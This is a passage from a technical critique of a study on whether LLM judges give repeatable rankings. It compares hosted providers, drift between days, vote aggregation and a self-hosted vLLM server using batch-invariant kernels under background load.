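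A later experiment in the same study came closer to a two-way verdict. Zhu and Zhang built sets of one correct solution and nine with a planted error, and had the judge rank 85 such sets four times within minutes. This gave 765 pairs of a correct and a flawed solution. The order changed between passes in 19 pairs, a waver fraction of 2.5% over four calls.

The judge was wrong far more often than it was inconsistent. It ranked the flawed solution above the correct one in about 12% of the comparisons, and since so few pairings changed, most of those wrong verdicts must have recurred in every pass. The kind of error in the flawed solution mattered more than its size. For large off-by-one errors, the judge preferred the correct solution only a third of the time, although that figure comes from just 36 comparisons.

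### The same day and the next day

Zhu and Zhang first called the changes in the replay "overnight drift", which suggested that the provider had altered something between the two days. To test this, they sent the 100 requests five times on each of two days, at least two hours apart. Two rounds from the same day agreed on a median of 80.5% of the exact rankings, and two rounds from different days agreed on 80.0%. The original 78% fell within the same-day range of 73% to 83%, so waiting overnight had probably made no difference, and they dropped the name.

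Before the test, the researchers decided to treat a difference of less than three percentage points between days as no real change. The measured difference was half a point, with a 95% interval from −3 to +4, so two days of data could not quite rule out a difference slightly above that threshold. A second round over five days gave 81.5% and 81.0%, with an interval from −1 to +3. Medians for individual days still ranged from 78.0% to 82.5%. Nothing the researchers recorded beforehand identified the least stable day, so an auditor could not have planned around it.

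These results make an unannounced change of model an unlikely explanation for most of the disagreement. They don't show whether verdicts requested at the same moment agree more than verdicts requested hours apart, because the rounds were always at least two hours apart. An auditor who wants independent verdicts therefore still has a reason to spread the requests out.

Rankings varied from one call to the next, so combining several calls should make them more stable. Zhu and Zhang simulated a Borda count, which gives each solution points for its place in each ranking and adds them up. Two combined rankings matched exactly 94% of the time with three calls each, 98% with five and 99.9% with nine. The simulation varied the rankings by swapping adjacent solutions, at a rate set to match the measured agreement. It may overstate agreement when solutions are almost exactly tied, just as a majority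 vote does little to stabilize a verdict that splits 55 to 45.

The thousand calls in the two-day test cost about 3 yuan. Zhu and Zhang point out that a pilot of that size would have shown them in advance that their 99% pass mark was unattainable. An auditor who plans to require a certain level of agreement from a judge can first measure the judge's actual level for a similar price.

#### Requests that were not quite what they seemed

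Zhu and Zhang describe the replayed requests as byte-identical, but their records for the original replay cover the settings they passed to the client library, not the bytes it sent. The difference mattered in a first attempt at the two-day test, when the instruction to switch reasoning off never reached the service. Every reply ran into the length limit, and none of the 100 contained a valid ranking. Zhu and Zhang excluded these calls, disclosed them and started again. The gap in the records probably doesn't affect the main result, because the later rounds compare new calls only with each other and showed about the same agreement.

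### Four providers and their fingerprints

The next test sent the 100 requests to four providers, again five times a day on two days, for a total of 4,000 calls. Apart from the model name and the address, the requests were almost the same. (Mistral rejects a seed, for example, so its requests had none.)

| Model | Median agreement on exact rankings, same day | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 87.9% | one value throughout |
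| GPT-4.1 | 85.0% | 19 values in one day |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 77.5% | none |
| Mistral Small | 74.0% | none |

For every provider, agreement between days differed from agreement within a day by at most half a point, and neither came near 99%. Zhu and Zhang conclude that switching providers did not help, which is true of these four choices. But each provider ran a different model, so the test cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of the service. *Cherry-pick Override* instead ran one judge on two services. An auditor choosing where to run a particular judge would need that kind of comparison, with repeated calls on each service.

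For one request, DeepSeek returned a bare list instead of the required format, with the same bytes in all ten rounds. Counting this request as a disagreement lowers DeepSeek's median to 87.0%, even though the reply never changed.

The fingerprints did little to predict which replies would match. OpenAI says updates that change its fingerprint may happen a few times a year, but the audit recorded 19 values in one day, and an earlier, abandoned run recorded 8 within 37 calls. Pairs of GPT-4.1 replies with the same fingerprint agreed 85.4% of the time, and pairs with different fingerprints agreed 88.4% of the time. DeepSeek's fingerprint, which lists the software build, the number format and a date, stayed constant throughout, yet about one ranking in eight changed. One would expect this if the variation comes from batching, which a fingerprint does not record.

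The researchers also checked whether the providers' interfaces behaved as documented and found four contradictions. Some services rejected settings that their documentation lists as ignored. One exceeded a documented limit on reply length 39-fold because reasoning was on by default. Another provider refused temperature zero and accepted only 0.6. Briefly testing each setting is therefore safer than relying on the documentation.

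### A self-hosted judge under load

Finally, Zhu and Zhang gave the same 100 requests to an open-weights judge on a self-hosted server. The server ran vLLM 0.11.0 in batch-invariant mode on a consumer GPU of the RTX 4090 class. They recorded a checksum of the weights and the exact software image, but not the driver version.

On the quiet server, the judge received one request at a time and judged the whole set five times. Under load, eight streams of other requests ran in the background.

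| Server | Disagreement among well-formed replies | Disagreement with malformed replies counted |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 1.28% | 7.2% |
| Eight background streams | 10.75% | 17.0% |

The 8.4-fold increase in disagreement under load reported in the study's summary comes from the first column. The second column, which is the preregistered measure, shows an increase of about 2.4-fold. The first column is still the better guide to rounding, because the second counts a reply as a disagreement even if it is malformed in the same way every time, as with DeepSeek's bare list. Load increased disagreement by about ten percentage points on either measure.

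The quiet figure is based on very few disagreements. Five passes over 100 requests give 1,000 pairs of replies, and the published percentages are consistent with 12 disagreements among 940 well-formed pairs. If one of a request's five replies gives a different ranking from the other four, that makes four disagreements, so three such requests could produce all 12. Under load, the percentages are consistent with 100 disagreements among 930 pairs.

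Because the weights, the requests and the machine stayed the same, the experiment is good evidence that background traffic can change a judge's output. The instability was similar in size to that of the hosted services. Agreement among well-formed replies was 89.25%, slightly higher than DeepSeek's 87.9%. The stricter figure of 83.0% falls within the providers' range, but about 7% of the pairs it covers contained a malformed reply. Zhu and Zhang do not claim that batching causes the disagreement on the hosted services, since they could not observe those servers.

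The audit's conclusion that batch-invariant kernels are "necessary but not sufficient" on this setup goes further than the test allows. To show that the kernels were necessary, the researchers would have had to repeat the test with batch-invariant mode off, but they varied only the load. The quiet server's higher agreement could have come entirely from sending one request at a time, which often makes ordinary kernels repeatable too. The comparison with hosted services doesn't show that the kernels were necessary either, because the self-hosted judge was a different model.

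If the kernels had worked as intended, the background streams should have made no difference. The kernels may have been insufficient, or they may not have been running at all.

#### Whether vLLM 0.11.0 supported the mode

The test used vLLM 0.11.0, whose standard release seems to have had neither a batch-invariant mode nor a guide to it. The release notes for the next version, 0.11.1, list a change called "Kernel-override Determinism [1/n]" as new. The vLLM developers' task list for batch invariance describes that change as the "basic framework" and lists the documentation as a separate item with a later number.

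The GPU was also outside the range that vLLM's developers supported in their guide for version 0.17.0, which came out long after the version in the test. The guide required a compute capability, the number NVIDIA gives each generation of GPUs, of 9.0 or higher. The H100 has a compute capability of 9.0, but the RTX 4090 has 8.9. vLLM's *env vars*, a page of the program's settings, gives the same minimum in a comment on the switch for the mode. A later edition of the guide lowers the requirement to 8.0, which would include this card, but even a supported card may not give exact repeats. For example, monishver11 describes a test of the mode that fails intermittently on the L4, a GPU of the same generation as the RTX 4090.

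If the standard release ignored the switch, Zhu and Zhang measured ordinary kernels, and their results would be close to what we would expect from the controlled experiments. Their software image may instead have contained a modified or unreleased version of vLLM in which the mode did run. In that case, the kernels may have failed on an unsupported GPU, or another part of the server may have varied. The small disagreement on the quiet server suggests that something other than batch size differed between passes, such as the reuse of stored prompt results or a kernel that doesn't always return exactly the same result.

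Under either explanation, this version on this card did not give repeatable rankings, and load made the problem considerably worse. The result is weak evidence against batch-invariant inference in general. With batch-invariant kernels on other setups, Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical replies, and none of Kadadekar's 55 previously unstable refusal labels changed.

A fairer test would use an H100 and a version of vLLM that documents the mode. It would run the hundred requests with the mode on and off, on a quiet server and a busy one. Five passes for each of the four combinations would take 2,000 calls. Zhu and Zhang originally wrote that a self-hosted judge with these kernels would be exactly repeatable by design. After their own test, they instead advised fixing the model and software first, then measuring the judge's stability under realistic load.
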